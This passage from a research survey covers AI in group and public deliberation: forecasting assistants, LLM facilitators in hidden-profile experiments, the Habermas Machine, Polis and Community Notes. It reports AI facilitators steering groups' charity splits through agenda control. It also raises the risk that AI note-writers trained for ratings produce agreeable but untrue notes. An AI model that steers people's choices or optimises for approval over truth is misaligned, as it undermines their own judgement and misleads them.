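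Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", but they don't expect it everywhere. Everyone in the tournament worked from the same standardised summaries, so no investor could use a private conversation with a founder. Although the managers' combined ranking was poor overall, with a correlation of 0.19, its top five projects raised 85 per cent as much as the five most successful ones, compared with 50 per cent for the best investor's top five. A human crowd may therefore be useful for finding a few exceptional cases even if it ranks the rest badly.

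### Forecasters with an AI assistant

Some experiments let people talk to an AI system while they forecast. In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger and Park (2024) gave 991 participants six forecasting questions. Some could consult an assistant designed to reason like a superforecaster. Others had one designed to be overconfident and prone to ignoring how often similar events happen. The control group had a weaker model that gave no specific forecasting advice.

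Both assistants made people 24 to 28 per cent more accurate than the control group. Without one question that had an unusually large effect on the results, the gains were 41 per cent for the good assistant and 29 per cent for the overconfident one. Even the deliberately flawed assistant helped, which suggests that the benefit didn't come only from the quality of the advice. The conversation may have made people think longer, but as Xu and colleagues observe, the experiment didn't isolate the cause. It also compared assisted people with other people, so it doesn't show that they improved on the assistant's own forecasts.

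The follow-up evidence is limited. In a preliminary pilot on a real-money prediction market, most people either copied the model and performed as well as it did, or used it to justify an earlier guess and did worse. A minority questioned the model's reasoning, combined it with their own, and did as well as the market or better. They stood out more for their curiosity, humility and ability to see other perspectives than for their cognitive ability.

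Keeping human and AI judgements separate may work better than having people and AI confer. In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) gave two models the median forecast of a human crowd. This improved the models' accuracy by 17 to 28 per cent, but averaging the human and machine forecasts worked better. A model given the human answer first may weight it wrongly, as people do with AI advice.

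Prediction markets with both human and AI traders give mixed results. In *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* (2026), participants forecast whether scientific findings would hold up when other researchers repeated the studies. Markets that combined humans and AI had the lowest error in sociology and political science, but human-only markets did best in psychology, and it would have been hard to choose the best arrangement in advance.

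Adding more AI advisers doesn't always improve people's decisions. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) gave 348 people tasks such as predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, with advice from simple AI models that were each right 70 per cent of the time. Three advisers helped people more than one did, but five gave no further benefit. When the advisers strongly agreed, people relied on them too much. A single dissenting model reduced the pressure to go along with the others, while wide disagreement left people confused.

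### A crowd that makes the same mistake

If many people consult similar models, their own errors could become more alike. Spiro calls this *epistemic monoculture*, by analogy with planting a single crop variety, which one disease can wipe out. AI help might improve each person's forecasts while making the crowd's mistakes less likely to cancel out.

Spiro looked for this effect in 179 Metaculus questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards what the AI models would later predict, but they also moved towards the eventual outcomes, as forecasts should when news arrives. After Spiro accounted for this, the remaining movement towards the AI forecasts was small and statistically insignificant. The crowd's forecasts hadn't become less varied either.

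This is weak evidence that no such effect exists. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23 per cent chance of detecting it. The second measurement also came from early 2023, when few forecasters can have been relying heavily on AI, and Metaculus attracts unusually skilled forecasters. *AI-augmented predictions* reports that Schoenegger and Park's experiment found no consistent support for the same loss of variety among ordinary participants, but the experiment used only six questions, too few to rule out the effect. Nobody has yet measured it in the ministries and companies that now use AI for advice.

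Spiro's data also suggest that models may have learned some of their biases from people. Before ChatGPT's launch, human forecasters already tended to err in the same subjects as the models, with a correlation of 0.87. This correlation covers only five broad subjects, so it is weak evidence. But if models did learn these biases from people, AI may reinforce mistakes that people were already making.

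Some AI forecasts also depend on human ones. For example, GPT-4.5 largely copied the market prices it was shown. An official who averages such a forecast with the market price counts the market twice.

Kim and colleagues simulated the consequences of shared judgements in hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen AI model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms had each picked a quarter of the applicants independently at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. With the AI models, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been poor candidates, but any whom the models underrated for the same mistaken reason could not get an interview elsewhere.

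Governments could have a similar problem. If American and Chinese officials consulted different models and both models predicted that a rushed AI project would be safe, each side might take the other's confidence as confirmation, even though both predictions could come from the same error.

### What people can still add

A person who is less accurate than an AI system can still improve its forecasts if their errors are different enough and the person's forecasts are given the right weight. Suppose the AI's typical error is 0.2, a human adviser's is 0.3, and their errors have a correlation of 0.4. The AI alone has a mean squared error of 0.04. Averaging the two forecasts equally raises it to 0.0445, but giving the adviser's forecast a weight of about 20 per cent lowers it to 0.037. In general, if neither forecaster is consistently too high or too low, including the weaker one at the right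 weight reduces the error whenever the correlation is less than the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger, which here is two-thirds.

This may be why adding the best investor didn't help in the Kickstarter tournament, where the researchers combined the rankings using simple methods rather than weights learned from past results. An organisation that makes hundreds of similar decisions could estimate those weights, but a cabinet deciding whether to sign a new kind of treaty has no such record, so it could easily give its own judgement too much or too little weight.

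People are most likely to make a combined forecast more accurate when they know something the AI doesn't. For example, an ambassador may have noticed a foreign minister avoid a question at dinner, which the AI can't find in any document. The ambassador should write down a forecast before reading the AI's, so that the two judgements stay separate. Someone should later check whether such forecasts improve the combined result, because advisers may overrate their private information. People will add less if AI systems gain access to the same information, or if people lose the skill to judge without AI.

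Accountability is another reason to keep people making decisions. As Berger and colleagues point out, the law can hold a human expert responsible for a decision, but not an algorithm. However, accountability can conflict with accuracy. Suppose an AI system correctly judges 95 per cent of applications to run a dangerous laboratory, and officials correctly judge 70 per cent. If their errors were independent, combining their judgements in a confirmation tree would lower accuracy from 95 to about 89 per cent. A parliament might accept some extra mistakes in return for having officials it can question and dismiss.

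That bargain makes sense only if the officials have enough time, information and authority to reject the AI's answer. Otherwise they take the blame for decisions they don't really control, and their signatures make the process look accountable without preserving much human influence.

Accuracy also can't settle every question about who should decide. The jury theorem applies only when there is a right answer. We may eventually learn from events whether the laboratory was safe, but not how much risk its neighbours should have accepted in exchange for a new vaccine.

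## AI facilitators in small groups

Counting separate votes works when each adviser can reach a sensible answer alone, but sometimes nobody can because the evidence is spread across the group. On a hiring committee, for example, one member may have watched a candidate teach, another may have read the grant record, and a third may have phoned a former colleague. Their separate votes can miss the best candidate even if each member reasons perfectly, so they need to share what they know. *Facilitation* means guiding such a discussion without supplying the answer, and several research teams have tested AI systems in that role.

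### Why groups miss what they jointly know

A *hidden profile* is a task in which a group can find the best option only if its members share facts that each holds alone. In an example from *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026), a committee of three must choose a professor from candidates A, B and C. The right choice is the candidate with the most "exceptional" ratings across ten attributes. All three members see four of the attributes, and each member also sees two that nobody else does.

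| Who sees the ratings | A is exceptional in | B is exceptional in | C is exceptional in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Citations | Publications | Editorial work, conferences |
| Only member 1 | Mentorship, teaching | – | – |
| Only member 2 | – | Funding, interdisciplinary work | – |
| Only member 3 | Collaborations | – | Research coverage |
| **Total** | **4** | **3** | **3** |

Member 1 sees three exceptional ratings for A, one for B and two for C, so prefers A. By the same count, member 2 prefers B and member 3 prefers C. A vote now would end in a three-way tie. If the members discuss only what they all know, C looks best. Member 2 needs to hear about A's mentorship, teaching and collaborations to see that A is best. If the discussion leaves out any one of these, A and B look equally good.

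Members of real groups tend to dwell on what everyone already knows and to mention facts that favour their own first choice. They may also hold on to that choice after hearing better evidence. *Quality of group decisions by board members*, a study of company boards, notes that groups usually stick with the option most members preferred beforehand.

Disagreement helps groups make better decisions. In *Group Decision Making in Hidden Profile Situations*, Schulz-Hardt, Brodbeck and colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose among four job candidates. Groups whose members all initially preferred the same wrong candidate hardly ever chose the right one. Groups that started out divided chose correctly significantly more often, even when nobody initially preferred the right candidate. In the two recent hidden-profile experiments described below, a little under a third of the groups without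 help chose correctly.

### A facilitator that didn't know the answer

Córdova and colleagues gave the hiring task to 138 online groups of three strangers. They told participants how to identify the right candidate and checked that the participants understood. Each group chatted by text for at least five minutes, and then the members voted separately. Each member earned a $1.50 bonus if all three voted for the right candidate.

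A third of the groups had no facilitator. Another third had an AI facilitator that posted messages to the whole group. In the remaining groups, each member had a private facilitator whose messages nobody else could see. Both kinds of facilitator used GPT-5 and worked in the same way:

1. The system checked the chat every ten seconds.
2. If there was a new message, the model scored three possible interventions from 0 to 100 for how much each would help at that moment.
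3. If the highest score was above 70, the model wrote a message of fewer than 75 words. Otherwise it stayed silent.
4. If somebody posted while it was working, the system discarded its draft and started again.

It could intervene in three ways:

- **Summary.** It listed what the group had said about each candidate and counted the exceptional ratings. The score for a summary rose when members were discussing several attributes at once or asked what they had covered.
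- **Nudge.** It invited someone to contribute. The score rose when a member had gone quiet or had spoken only in general terms.
- **Devil's advocate.** It argued for a different candidate. The score rose when everyone agreed quickly and nobody had raised an objection.

Suppose all three members settle on C after a few messages about conferences and editorial work. The model might score a summary at 55, a nudge at 65 and a devil's advocate message at 85. It would then point out that someone had called A's citations exceptional, and ask what else the members knew about A.

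The facilitator had no access to the ratings, so it couldn't determine by itself that A was best. But its instructions for the shared version listed which member held information about which attributes, which few real facilitators would know. Its summaries also counted exceptional ratings, which was the rule for choosing the winner, so once the members had mentioned enough facts, a summary nearly gave them the answer.

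All three members voted for the right candidate in 32.6 per cent of groups without a facilitator, and in 56.5 per cent of groups with either a shared facilitator or private ones. Groups with a shared facilitator revealed an average of 2.3 private facts about A, compared with 1.7 in groups without a facilitator. Groups with private facilitators revealed 1.9, which wasn't significantly more than in groups without one.

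### More agreement or better judgement

This measure counts a group as wrong if two members vote for A and one holds out, so a facilitator could improve the result just by getting people to agree. The odds ratios that Córdova and colleagues report for unanimous voting imply the following counts.

| Result | No facilitator | Private facilitators | Shared facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous for the right candidate | 15 | 26 | 26 |
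| Unanimous for a wrong candidate | 8 | 11 | 12 |
| Split vote | 23 | 9 | 8 |
| Share of unanimous groups that were right | 65% | 70% | 68% |

Facilitation produced many more unanimous groups, but the share of those groups that were right barely changed. The number of unanimously wrong groups also rose by three or four. Most of the extra agreement was on A, so the facilitators did more than push people to agree. But the counts don't show which way the split groups leaned. If most of the 23 split groups without a facilitator had two votes for A, a majority vote would have worked at least as well as an AI facilitator.

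Another of their analyses helps separate the two effects. The researchers worked out whether the facts each member had seen by the end pointed to A. The shared facilitator led to 11 more right decisions than no facilitator, and 7 of these came from groups with at least two members whose facts pointed to A. The private facilitators also led to 11 more, but 9 of those came from groups with at most one such member.

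The shared facilitator therefore seems to have helped groups pool their knowledge. The private ones may mostly have helped groups agree with member 1, who happened to prefer the right option, A, from the start. These numbers are small, and the researchers treat this analysis as exploratory.

### More facts but no better choice

An earlier, larger experiment had a less encouraging result. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three invented cities to host a sporting event. If each favourable fact counts as 1 and each unfavourable fact as −1, the full set of 30 facts gives Eldoron 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But the facts given to each member gave Myloria 3 and Eldoron only 1 or 2, so all five had reason to start out preferring the same wrong city.

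Some groups had no help, and some saw a single message encouraging them to share what they knew. In others, an untrained sixth participant acted as facilitator. GPT-4o facilitated the rest, posting every 90 seconds during the ten-minute discussion. The researchers told both kinds of facilitator to make sure everyone spoke and to keep track of the pros and cons.

Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned about three more facts than unaided groups. Every member contributed at least one new fact in 61 per cent of the AI-facilitated groups, compared with 39 per cent of the unaided ones. This may be partly because the AI often called on people by name. It addressed a particular member in 68 per cent of its messages, while human facilitators did so in 25 per cent of theirs. Some participants found this useful, but others felt singled out.

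But only 23 per cent of the AI-facilitated groups chose Eldoron, compared with 31 per cent of the unaided groups and 30 per cent of those with a human facilitator. Chance could explain these differences. A rough 95 per cent interval for the AI's effect is −23 to +6 percentage points, so an improvement as large as the 24 points in the hiring task is unlikely here.

Many of these groups mentioned enough facts to favour Eldoron but chose another city. If every group had added up the pros and cons its members mentioned, 63 per cent of the AI-facilitated groups and 60 per cent of the unaided groups would have chosen Eldoron. Their decisions depended more on what they had heard about Myloria than about the other cities, perhaps because everyone had started out preferring Myloria.

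The scoring assumes that every fact matters equally. Someone who cared much more about transport than about friendly residents could reasonably have preferred another city, so some of the "wrong" choices may not have been mistakes.

### Steering a decision that has no right answer

A facilitator can also change a group's decision without improving it. *Steering* is a shift in a group's decision that comes from the facilitator or tool rather than from the members' reasons.

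*Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* (Parisi, Thain and colleagues, 2026) looked for such shifts in two studies with 879 participants, who helped divide $7,200 in real donations among nine charities. In each round, the three members of a group privately split a budget between three charities, discussed it for five minutes, and privately split it again. Groups whose members' final splits were closer together had more say over the donations.

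One study compared facilitators that used three different models. The other study compared 225 groups that had either no facilitator or one of two AI facilitators. The first facilitator mostly summarised the discussion. The second responded with questions when it detected problems such as hasty agreement or a member who had gone quiet.

On a 100-point scale of agreement, discussion brought members 28.9 points closer together without a facilitator, 31.8 points with the summariser and 26.4 points with the questioner. These differences weren't significant. The facilitators had little room to help, because at least half of the unaided discussions ended in complete agreement.

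The facilitators affected how groups divided the money. Groups gave the Global Fund for Women 5.5 percentage points less of the budget with the questioner, and 3.8 points less with the summariser, than with no facilitator. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, and nine charities and two facilitators gave them 18 chances to find a difference. But they report a p-value below 0.001, which would remain significant after a standard correction for 18 comparisons.

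The transcripts suggest how this can happen. In one group, a member had given two animal charities half the money each and an orphans' charity nothing, but offered to change the split. Gemini repeated it to the group and, when a second member said it would be fine, presented it as a proposal and asked everyone to confirm it, which they did. In another group, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before any member had suggested one, and a member replied with just the letter of an option. That is a small case of agenda control, and it would matter more if an AI system were summarising the views of thousands of people.

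A shift alone doesn't prove that the AI overrode the members' own reasons, because the questioner may have prompted some people to think of better ones. Researchers could check by giving members the full case for every charity a few weeks later and asking which split they would still support.

Participants generally preferred having a facilitator, and many said it made the discussion more inclusive. But the number of messages varied about as much between members as it did without one, and the total fell slightly, from 15 per discussion to 14. Participants rated how heard they felt at an average of 4.4 out of 5 with either facilitator and 4.5 without one. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion". Members might be heard better without speaking more often, but these ratings give no sign of that. An organisation that judged a facilitator only by whether people liked it could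 easily miss both the lack of improvement and the steering.

### Why the results differ

The three experiments differed in many ways at once.

| | Córdova and colleagues | Alsobay and colleagues | Parisi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choices | Three different candidates, one of them right | The same wrong city | Varied |
| Right answer | Yes, by a simple count | Yes, if every fact matters equally | No |
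| Measure of success | All three members right | Majority right | Members closer together |
| Reward | Bonus for a unanimous right choice | Flat fee | More say over donations for groups that agreed |
| When the AI spoke | When a score passed 70 | Every 90 seconds | When the model judged it useful |
| Model | GPT-5 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku, GPT-5 mini |

**Members' first choices** probably explain much of the difference between the two tasks. Every group in the hiring task began with a disagreement, and one member already preferred the right candidate. In the city task, nobody had a reason to argue for Eldoron at the start. The older research found that groups in that position rarely succeed, and a facilitator that only collects facts does little to change a preference that everyone shares.

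**The rule for choosing** probably mattered too. People in the hiring task knew they had to count exceptional ratings, so a good summary nearly gave them the answer. *Listing and Structuring of Discussion Content* found that people working alone were also more likely to identify the best option when they listed and structured all the information. In the city task, members could see the same list of pros and cons and still disagree about which ones mattered.

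The measure of success also made it easier for a facilitator to improve the score in the hiring experiment. Only half of the unaided groups there voted unanimously, so helping people agree could raise the score considerably. In the city task, about 90 per cent of groups were unanimous and the score required only a majority, so more agreement would hardly have helped.

**Timing** is a weaker explanation. In the city task, messages that averaged 79 words and arrived every 90 seconds may well have distracted people. But the facilitators in the charity task also chose when to speak, and they didn't significantly increase agreement.

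**Devil's advocate messages** may have helped in the hiring task, but nobody has tested them separately from the summaries and nudges. *Uncovering hidden profiles* reports an experiment without AI in which groups that used a devil's advocate made better decisions but also had more personal conflict. The benefit may be smaller when the hidden profile is stronger, according to the paper.

Pay alone can't explain the results, because groups with and without a facilitator had the same incentives within each experiment. The bonus may have given people in the hiring task more reason to use the facilitator's help. A better model might also have helped in the city task, but GPT-4o already drew out more facts, and many groups went wrong after that.

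The evidence best fits the view that a facilitator helps when somebody already favours the right option and everyone agrees on how to compare the options. A cabinet whose members all wrongly believe that a rushed AI project is safe would be more like the groups in the city task. Córdova and colleagues suggest the obvious next experiment, which is to repeat the hiring task with three members who all start by preferring the same wrong candidate.

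### Help before the discussion

An AI system can also prepare people for a meeting without taking part in it. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, with 391 groups of three that discussed policies such as police use of live facial recognition. Before the discussion, some participants spent seven minutes with a chatbot that asked what they believed, which parts they knew and which they were assuming, and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and the rest watched an unrelated video.

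Groups that had used the chatbot then had better discussions, according to an AI judge that scored each message for qualities such as justification and respect for counterarguments. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the typical group that had watched the video. The benefit was concentrated in groups whose members disagreed. Writing alone didn't improve the discussions, and it left people with slightly more extreme views than the video did.

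The chatbot and the judge were the same model, Gemma 4, so the judge may have favoured a style of argument that the chatbot encouraged, though the researchers checked its scores against another model and against human ratings of 108 messages. A more important limitation is that the researchers measured how people argued, not whether they reached better decisions. By the end, people who had used the chatbot had changed their minds about as much as everyone else, although more of them had done so before the discussion.

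AI systems can also argue in front of the group. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), participants chose between two statements about an unfamiliar technology, read a debate in which one copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended the true statement and another defended the false one, and then chose again. The researchers deliberately included many people who started with a mistaken belief about the subject.

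The debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent. When participants instead questioned a single AI that argued for one answer, right or wrong, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent. Hearing both sides therefore seems to help people correct mistakes. But the debate condition had only about 90 people, so their final accuracy wasn't clearly better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

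Among AI judges weaker than the debaters, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9 to 90.4 per cent after reading the debate, while the small model Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. A committee that has a cheaper model read the debate to save time could therefore get worse judgements than if the model hadn't read it.

Some participants also discussed the debate in a group afterwards. Discussion did not improve accuracy, which was 63 per cent before it and 62 per cent after. Counting participants' separate votes was about as accurate. Discussion may not have helped because everyone had read the same arguments and nobody had a fact the others lacked. When the researchers required panels of three AI judges to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49 to 44 per cent, which is another reason not to treat agreement as a sign of good judgement.

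### A trial in a real committee

All these experiments used strangers who met once online. A real committee has a chair, old rivalries and members who may lose something by sharing what they know. Researchers could test whether AI facilitators help such committees by working with hospital panels that diagnose difficult cases. The radiologist, the surgeon and the family doctor each know something different, and later tests often show who was right.

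The researchers would randomly assign cases to an AI facilitator, a trained human facilitator, no facilitator, or a simple form on which members list their facts and vote before they talk. The form matters because it's cheap, and it might provide much of the benefit. Before and after each meeting, every member would privately record a diagnosis and a level of confidence. The researchers would then measure:

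- **Accuracy**, for each member's private answer and the majority's, as well as for the panel's official decision. This would separate better judgement from mere agreement.
- **Pooling**, by checking which of the facts that only one member knew came up in the meeting, and whether anyone changed their mind because of them.
- **Steering**, by giving the same case file to several panels with different facilitators. If the recommendations consistently varied with the facilitator, and members couldn't give reasons for the difference, the tool would be steering them.
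- **Lasting support**, by asking members some weeks later, with all the evidence in front of them, whether they still agreed with the treatment they had recommended.
- **Dependence**, by taking the facilitator away after several months and seeing whether the panel did worse than it had before the trial.

The trial would have to be large. If unaided panels were right about a third of the time, researchers would need roughly 250 cases in each arm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement to 45 per cent. They would need more cases if the same panels handled many of them.

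## AI in public deliberation

Unlike a hospital panel, which can eventually learn whether its diagnosis was right, a town deciding whether to accept a data centre often can't learn whether it chose correctly, because residents disagree about values as well as facts. Public deliberation can produce agreement, legitimacy or correctness, and a group can achieve any of these without the others. *Agreement* means that more people support the same position. *Legitimacy* means that even the losing side has good reason to accept how the group reached its decision. *Correctness* means that people's factual beliefs are true. Most studies of AI in public deliberation have measured agreement.

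### What citizens achieve without AI

The political scientist James Fishkin developed the *deliberative poll* to find out what the public would think about an issue if it had time and good information. Organisers survey a random sample of the public and bring them together, usually for a long weekend. Participants read briefings checked by experts with opposing views, discuss the proposals in small moderated groups, and question experts who disagree with each other. Then they answer the survey again in private. Nobody asks them to reach a consensus, so they have less reason to go along with the majority.

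*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poll called America in One Room, which brought 526 registered voters to Dallas in September 2019. The voters discussed 47 proposals on subjects such as immigration and health care. Republicans and Democrats started out extremely polarised on 26 of these, and by the end they had moved closer together on 22 of the 26, 19 of them significantly, according to Stanford News (2021). A control group of 844 voters answered the same questions without deliberating. In earlier polls, people who received information but did not discuss it changed their minds little or not at all, so discussion seems to matter.

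These results measure agreement and people's considered opinions, so they don't show that the participants favoured better policies. The new opinions also may not last. PolicyEd (2022) reports that participants eventually returned to their old views, although they were more likely to take part in civil society in the long run. A government would therefore have to choose between following the opinions people held at the end of the weekend and those they hold at the next election.

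Fishkin also described a *trilemma*. Public decision-making should include as many people as possible, give them an equal voice and let them think the issues through, but it is hard to do all three at once. Elections include everyone equally but don't require much thought. Online forums let anyone join a discussion, but organised groups can dominate it. Deliberative polls offer equality and careful discussion, but only to a few hundred people. If 1,000 people took turns speaking for 45 seconds each, a single round would take twelve and a half hours.

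Splitting people into small groups solves that problem but normally requires many moderators. *Scaling Dialogue for Democracy* (2025) tested an automated moderator in a 2021 deliberative poll on climate policy, with 962 Americans in 104 video groups. The software managed a queue of 45-second turns, prompted quiet people to speak and intervened when someone was uncivil. It also asked each group whether they had discussed a proposal enough.

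Participants' views changed significantly on 66 of 72 questions. On many proposals, Republican support rose from about 35 per cent to 55 per cent or more, while Democrats became more willing to include new nuclear plants. On 22 of the 27 most polarised questions, the change differed significantly from that in a control group of 661 people. Participants rated the platform at least as highly as people in other projects had rated human moderators. But no group in this experiment had a human moderator, so the experiment can't show which works better.

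Almost all the changes were towards doing more about climate change. Participants also became more likely to agree with factual statements about it, so some may have changed their minds because they were better informed. But the control group received neither the briefings nor the discussion, so a comparison with it can't show how much each contributed. If a briefing were slanted, even a perfectly fair moderator could lead many groups to the same slanted conclusion.

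### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind built an AI system to write a statement that a whole group can support. It named the system the Habermas Machine after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system works as follows:

1. Each member privately writes a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
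2. A language model reads the opinions and writes many candidate group statements.
3. A second model predicts how each member would rank the candidates, based on that member's opinion.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if it were counting votes, and shows the leading statements to the members, who rank them for themselves.
5. Members privately criticise the winner. The system uses their criticisms to write new candidates, and the members rank these too.

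The rule for counting votes matters because a language model may write several versions of the same idea. Suppose five of nine members want to lower the voting age, and two nearly identical statements support doing so. If members voted only for their first choice, the five might split three to two between these statements, and both would lose to an opposing statement with four votes. The Habermas Machine uses a rule that compares statements in pairs. Under this rule, either of the similar statements beats the opposing one by five to four, so the duplicate does not cost the majority its win.

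Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested the system with 5,734 people in Britain (*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, 2024). In one experiment, 75 groups each had a human mediator, a randomly chosen participant who received training and could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, a modest margin over trained amateurs. The system used a language model that is now very old.

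In other groups, the researchers asked members which side they were on before and after using the machine. The gap between the larger and smaller sides grew by about eight percentage points on average, as if a 60–40 split had become 64–36. It didn't grow when people only read one another's opinions. But in an exploratory analysis, groups converged similarly when a human mediator's statement had won, so the benefit may come from a good common statement, whoever writes it. In 60 per cent of rounds, participants said their view hadn't changed.

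The machine's statements reflected minority opinions as well as the majority's. Minorities made up 29 per cent of members on average, and in an analysis of the wording, their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent after the criticisms. Still, people's own views moved towards the majority more often than towards the minority.

The researchers then ran a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the British population. It met for three one-hour sessions, without the expert testimony that such assemblies usually hear. Support for reducing the prison population rose from 60 to 75 per cent, and for easier entry for asylum seekers from 39 to 51 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't change. When many separate groups shift in the same direction, the tool may be steering them. Tessler and colleagues looked for a link between slanted statements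 and changes of mind and found no significant one, but their estimate was too imprecise to rule out a moderate effect.

None of these experiments tested whether the groups' views became more accurate. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the machine doesn't check facts and may turn ill-informed opinions into an ill-informed statement. If all five members of a group wrongly believed that 16-year-olds could already vote in British general elections, the machine could write a clear statement repeating this error, and all five might endorse it.

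#### From five people to a thousand

No independent team appears to have repeated the comparison with human mediators. *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by many of the same researchers, discusses how the system might grow but reports no new trial. A modern model can read thousands of opinions at once, but the researchers worry that its statements might then be bland or include opinions nobody expressed, and that no person could easily check them.

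One proposal is to build the statement in layers. A thousand residents could form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would write a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in ten clusters of ten, and combine the ten results into a final statement. Residents could check whether their own table's statement was fair, and anyone could trace how it contributed to the final one.

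Summarising in layers could also hide a minority's objections. If two people at each of 100 tables oppose a plan, and every table's statement omits their objection, the next layer will have no record that 200 people oppose it. The machine gave minorities extra weight in groups of five, which is encouraging, but researchers would need to test whether minority objections remain after three rounds of summarising.

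The system could also treat people unequally when it predicts their rankings, since it may misjudge those who write in non-standard English or struggle to explain their views. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing participants the predictions so that they can correct them. A newer general-purpose model wouldn't necessarily predict better. In the 2024 study, a small model trained on participants' actual rankings outperformed a much larger one without that training.

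#### Agreement without conversation

Members of these groups never talk to each other. Tessler and colleagues see some advantages in this, because people may be more honest in private and can't dominate the discussion. Members can also endorse a statement as a fair account of their disagreement without giving up their own view.

An article in Communications of the ACM objects that the 2024 study measured agreement and endorsement but left out social factors, and argues that mutual respect requires people to engage with each other directly. Direct engagement seems to have mattered in Dallas, where one of the organisers said participants "began to see one another as human beings". *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) describes a related objection, that Habermas himself never argued for organising deliberation around reaching consensus.

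MINT Research's *Letter in Science (2025)* summarises a response by Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg, who suggest that participants may overestimate the machine's objectivity because they misunderstand design choices, such as how it ranks statements. If so, their high fairness ratings would be weak evidence of legitimacy. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) reports a study in which people were less willing to join a deliberation run by AI, especially if they were already sceptical of AI. The study described AI-run deliberation to people without showing them any of its results, so good experiences might change their minds.

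### Finding support across opposing groups

*Bridging* means ranking statements by their support among people who usually disagree. Polis, an open-source consultation platform, uses it to find common ground without asking anyone to write a joint statement. Participants submit comments of up to 140 characters and vote on other people's, but can't reply to them. Here is how six residents might vote on a planned data centre:

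| Comment | Ana | Ben | Cara | Dev | Eli | Fay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It will bring jobs we need. | Agree | Agree | Agree | Disagree | Disagree | Pass |
| The council should refuse permission. | Disagree | Disagree | Pass | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| The company should pay for its own power lines. | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree |
| The library should open on Sundays. | Agree | Agree | Agree | Agree | Pass | Agree |

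The software represents each person's votes as a row of numbers, places people who vote alike close together on a map, and divides them into groups. Here it would put Ana, Ben and Cara in one group and the others in another. It would then pick out the comments with strong support in both groups, which are the ones about power lines and the library.

The comment about power lines could help the council, because it is a condition both sides would support. But the residents still disagree about whether to allow the data centre, and the library has nothing to do with it. A Dutch civic association had a similar problem. *Computing consensus* (Connor, 2026) quotes its leader, who saw "no substantive connections" between the comments that Polis had identified as consensus. The association stopped using Polis after one experiment.

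Connor argues that Polis creates "illusions of consensus" because it finds a pattern in votes on isolated comments and presents it as a view that a public has worked out together. This is a strong objection to treating the results as a decision. It matters less if a council uses them to plan a meeting where residents can discuss why they agree about the power lines and what that implies for the rest of the plan.

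#### Community Notes

The social network X uses bridging to decide which corrections to display. In its Community Notes system, users propose notes that add context to a post, and other users rate them. A simplified version of the calculation predicts each rating as

h + v × s

where h is how helpful people find the note regardless of their politics, v is the rater's viewpoint and s is the note's slant. The system estimates all three from patterns in the ratings, and displays a note only if h is high enough.

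Suppose left-leaning raters have a viewpoint of −1 and right-leaning raters have +1. A "helpful" rating counts as 1 and an "unhelpful" one as 0. If ninety left-leaning raters all find a note helpful and ten right-leaning raters all find it unhelpful, the values that fit are h = 0.5 and a slant of s = −0.5, because 0.5 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and 0.5 + (1 × −0.5) = 0. If 80 per cent of each side finds a second note helpful, its h is 0.8 and its s is 0. With a threshold of 0.7 for h, X would display only the second note, even though 90 per cent of raters found the first helpful and only 80 per cent found the second helpful.

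This makes it hard for one side to win by sending more raters. But h measures agreement between the sides, not truth, so a correct note fails if one side rejects it, and a false note passes if both sides believe it. Tessler and colleagues cite research in which Community Notes and similar crowd-sourced checks in Taiwan identified low-quality information, so agreement across sides can be a useful sign of accuracy in practice. It is probably least useful on the most divisive subjects, where people most need a reliable check.

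The method also takes time, and the false post keeps spreading while a note collects ratings from both sides. In July 2025 X began letting AI systems write notes, with human users still rating them. AI can draft a note within seconds of a post, but that doesn't speed up the ratings. If developers train AI writers to earn high ratings, the writers may also learn to produce notes that both sides like, whether or not the notes are true.

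#### Several statements instead of one

There may be no single statement that everyone in a town can support. *Generative social choice* produces a short list of statements that together represent the range of opinions. In *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues suggest that the method's mathematical guarantees could ease worries about AI summaries that leave people out.

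Suppose five statements must represent 100 residents, with each statement representing 20 people. A language model looks for a statement that 20 of the residents would all rate highly. The system adds it to the list, sets those 20 people aside and repeats the process with the remaining residents until everyone has a statement. Twenty residents who share a strong view should therefore get a statement close to that view, however unpopular the view is with the other 80.

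The guarantee holds only if the model can find suitable statements and predict how people would rate them. It concerns fair representation, which contributes to legitimacy, but the five statements may contradict one another, and the council still has to decide what to do.

### What officials do with the results

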